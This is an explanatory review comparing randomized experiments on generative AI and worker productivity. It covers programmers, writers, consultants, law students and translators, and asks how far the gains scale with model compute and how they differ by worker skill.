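The 27% saving in Acemoglu's formula came from studies that compared workers who had one AI tool with workers who had none. Most researchers used that design when Merali ran the translation experiment, but it cannot show how much a better model would add. Merali assigned thirteen different models, so he could estimate how productivity changed with training compute as well as the effect of having AI at all. Five months earlier, a group of computer scientists had published a similar experiment that varied the model programmers used, but they tested fewer models and did not relate their results to training compute.

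### Trials of a single tool

For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, to write a simple web server in JavaScript. Forty-five had GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer types, and fifty worked without it. Thirty-five people in each group finished. The Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the other group took 161, so the Copilot group took 55.8% less time (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft, which sell Copilot.

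Noy and Zhang ran a larger experiment in early 2023 for *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 453 marketers, consultants, managers and other professionals to write press releases, short reports and delicate emails, and offered half of them ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Access to ChatGPT cut the average time from 27 minutes to about 16 and raised grades by 18%. A third of the group with ChatGPT reported handing in its first answer unedited, and most of the others changed little. On average, the group's work earned no higher grades than ChatGPT's raw output.

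*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), whose results first circulated in September 2023, tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Of these, 385 developed an idea for a new shoe in 18 steps, from market research to a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the steps and worked 25.1% faster, and graders scored their answers about 32% higher.

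| Experiment | Workers | Task | AI system | Time saved compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 programmers | One web server | GitHub Copilot | 55.8% |
| Noy and Zhang | 453 professionals | Business writing | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 40% |
| Dell’Acqua and colleagues | 385 consultants | Developing a shoe | GPT-4 | 25.1% |
| Merali, 2024 | 300 translators | Translating paragraphs | Thirteen models, pooled | 31.1% |

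Developers have long since replaced all of these systems, so the percentages are historical and do not describe what current AI can do.

Merali's 12.3% figure does not belong in the table because it comes from comparing people who all had AI. Peng and colleagues tested only one tool, so their data cannot show how the effect changes with training compute. The two kinds of figure can still be combined. On Merali's straight-line fit, a model with ten times the average compute would have raised the translators' saving from 31.1% to about 39.6% of the time taken without AI.

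Merali's 31.1% is only loosely comparable with the other results in the table. It averages over thirteen models, including weak ones, while each of the other experiments used a single product. The control groups also worked under different conditions. Peng and colleagues let theirs search the web, and between 10% and 20% of Noy and Zhang's control group used ChatGPT anyway, which shrinks the measured effect. Peng and colleagues also rewarded speed, paying $160 for finishing within half an hour and $20 for taking more than two and a half hours, whereas Merali's bonus depended on the grade. The standard error in Merali's table gives his access effect a 95% range of about 14% to 48%, so chance alone could explain why Copilot appeared to save programmers more time than AI saved translators.

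### Trials that vary the model

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reported the earlier experiment with programmers. In it, 243 people, mostly computer science students, spent 35 minutes on short coding problems, using either one of seven language models or none. People using the 34-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Code Llama finished tasks 22.8% faster than people using the 7-billion-parameter chat version, with a 95% range of 2.8% to 38.7%.

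Because both models belong to the same family, this comparison comes closer to isolating scale than anything in the translation paper. If Meta trained both on the same amount of text, the larger model took about five times the compute, and the result implies roughly 31% less time per tenfold increase in compute. The range for that figure is about 4% to 51%, which includes Merali's 12.3%.

Still better models brought smaller gains in speed. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than the larger Code Llama on a standard coding benchmark, but people using it were only 8.3% faster, a difference that could be due to chance. People with GPT-4o were no faster than people with GPT-3.5, though this evidence is weaker because Mozannar and colleagues added the GPT-4o group later and did not randomly assign people to it. The results look more like gains that flatten out than a constant percentage saving for each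 tenfold increase in compute. But most of the models had only 25 to 35 users each, so the researchers could easily have missed a gain as large as Merali's slope implies.

Studies of legal work provide a rougher comparison. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently. *AI-Powered Lawyering*, by Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), tested two newer tools: OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview and Vincent AI, a commercial product that retrieves legal sources. The 127 students each did two tasks with o1-preview, two with Vincent and two without AI, according to Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan Law School's magazine. Both tools clearly raised quality, and productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks.

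The improvement since GPT-4 suggests that better models give larger gains, at least in quality. However, it comes from separate trials with different tasks, and Merali's 2025 experiment found no such improvement. Comparing the two newer tools also reveals little about the effect of the model. In an earlier draft of *AI-Powered Lawyering*, the productivity gains ranged from 34% to 140% with o1-preview and from 38% to 115% with Vincent, so neither was clearly ahead. Vincent ran on GPT-4o with added legal features, according to Barry's (2024) registration of the trial, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*, so the trial compared products as well as models.

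### Uneven results across tasks

The other 373 consultants in the Boston Consulting Group experiment had to identify which of a company's brands had the most growth potential. Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed the case so that the spreadsheet pointed to the wrong brand and only the interview notes revealed the problem. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants chose correctly, compared with 70.6% of those given GPT-4 and 60% of those given both GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting.

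The consultants with GPT-4 nevertheless finished 18% to 30% sooner. Graders who did not know the right answer also rated their recommendations as more coherent, even when the recommendations were wrong. A researcher who measured only speed and coherence would have found a gain in productivity. Merali's measure of translation quality is less vulnerable to this problem because professional translators can check a paragraph against the English original.

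Dell'Acqua and colleagues were not writing about Merali's work, but their results make it harder to describe the gains from compute with a single slope. Suppose a job consists of ten equally long tasks, and a model saves 30% of the time on each task it can handle and nothing on the rest. If every tenfold increase in compute lets models handle two more tasks, each increase shortens the job by 6% of its original length, and the slope looks steady. If models become able to handle seven of the tasks at about the same level of compute, most of the gain arrives at once, and a researcher who measured the slope using smaller models would have found almost no gain.

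Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that a new model may be able to do a task its predecessor got wrong. Even a fairly weak language model can attempt a short translation, so Merali's slope probably reflects steady improvement at something the models could already do. The slope is little help in predicting when models will become reliable at work they now get wrong, which may matter more for a ten-year forecast.

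### Larger gains for weaker workers

Merali's claim that lower-skilled translators gained four times as much as higher-skilled ones depends on how he calculated the percentages. In his regression, a tenfold increase in compute saved the slower half about 90 seconds per text and the faster half a little over 20, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.017). He divided both savings by roughly the same average time, but the regression implies that, with a model, the slower half took about 600 seconds per text and the faster half about 233. Relative to each group's own time, the savings were about 15% and 10%, so the slower translators gained one and a half times as much. This recalculation uses Merali's own table, and no critic seems to have published it.

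The other trials' findings are more consistent on quality than on speed. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, ChatGPT raised the grades of people who had done poorly on an initial unaided task by one to two points out of seven, but didn't change the grades of people who had done well. Both groups saved about ten minutes. Choi and colleagues found that quality improved most among the weakest law students, but time savings were roughly equal whatever a student's initial speed. In Peng and colleagues' trial, less experienced programmers appeared to gain more from Copilot, though the result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

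Among the Boston consultants, the weaker half improved by 31% and the stronger half by 11%, according to *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. Those percentages probably exaggerate the difference, because the researchers compared consultants' grades with AI to their own grades on an earlier task, and people selected for one poor score tend to do better the next time even without help. Noy and Zhang avoided this problem by comparing people with similar first grades, some with ChatGPT and some without.

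The pattern has exceptions. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite a study of small-business owners in Kenya in which AI advice helped the stronger owners, while the weaker ones tended to do worse when they followed it. All of these studies also measure the effect of having access to AI. Weaker workers could gain more from access without gaining more from a larger model, so the other trials support Merali's result only indirectly.

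### Work in real settings

The review *AI and jobs* (2025) notes that laboratory experiments are better at isolating causes, while field experiments better capture how people behave at work. For software, the two have given quite different results. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui and colleagues (2025), combined three field experiments in which Microsoft, Accenture and another large company offered an AI coding assistant to randomly chosen developers. Across 4,867 developers, those who used the assistant completed about 26% more tasks. Peng and colleagues' programmers finished in 55.8% less time, which is equivalent to completing about 126% more in the same time. The results differ partly because developers spend only some of their week writing code, and the companies counted output over the whole week.

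METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, obtained a less favourable result in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. Peng and colleagues' programmers had instead underestimated their gain, guessing 35%. The METR developers mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also the largest model in the translation experiment, so a model at the top of Merali's scale did not guarantee time savings in a different kind of work.

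METR then repeated the trial with newer tools. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), it estimated that returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, although neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. The change since 2025 is consistent with better models helping more, but the developers also had more practice with AI. METR considered the new estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and others held back tasks they expected AI to speed up.

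This reluctance will make the effect of access to AI harder to measure, because that requires a group that works without it. Merali's design doesn't need such a group to estimate how productivity changes with training compute, since a researcher can give everyone a model and vary which one they get. However, people used to the best models may object to being given a weak one.

Evidence on pay comes mainly from studies without random assignment. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations and linked their answers to official records. Users of AI chatbots reported saving about 3% of their working time, but the economists found almost no effect on earnings or hours and ruled out average changes larger than 2%. Workers and employers had chosen whether to adopt the chatbots. Dell'Acqua and colleagues note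 that early users are disproportionately male and confident with technology. Users and non-users may therefore differ in ways that are hard to adjust for.

The Danish result is compatible with Merali's because employees on a monthly salary who finish a report an hour early earn the same as before, while translators paid a fixed fee per text earn more per hour when they work faster.
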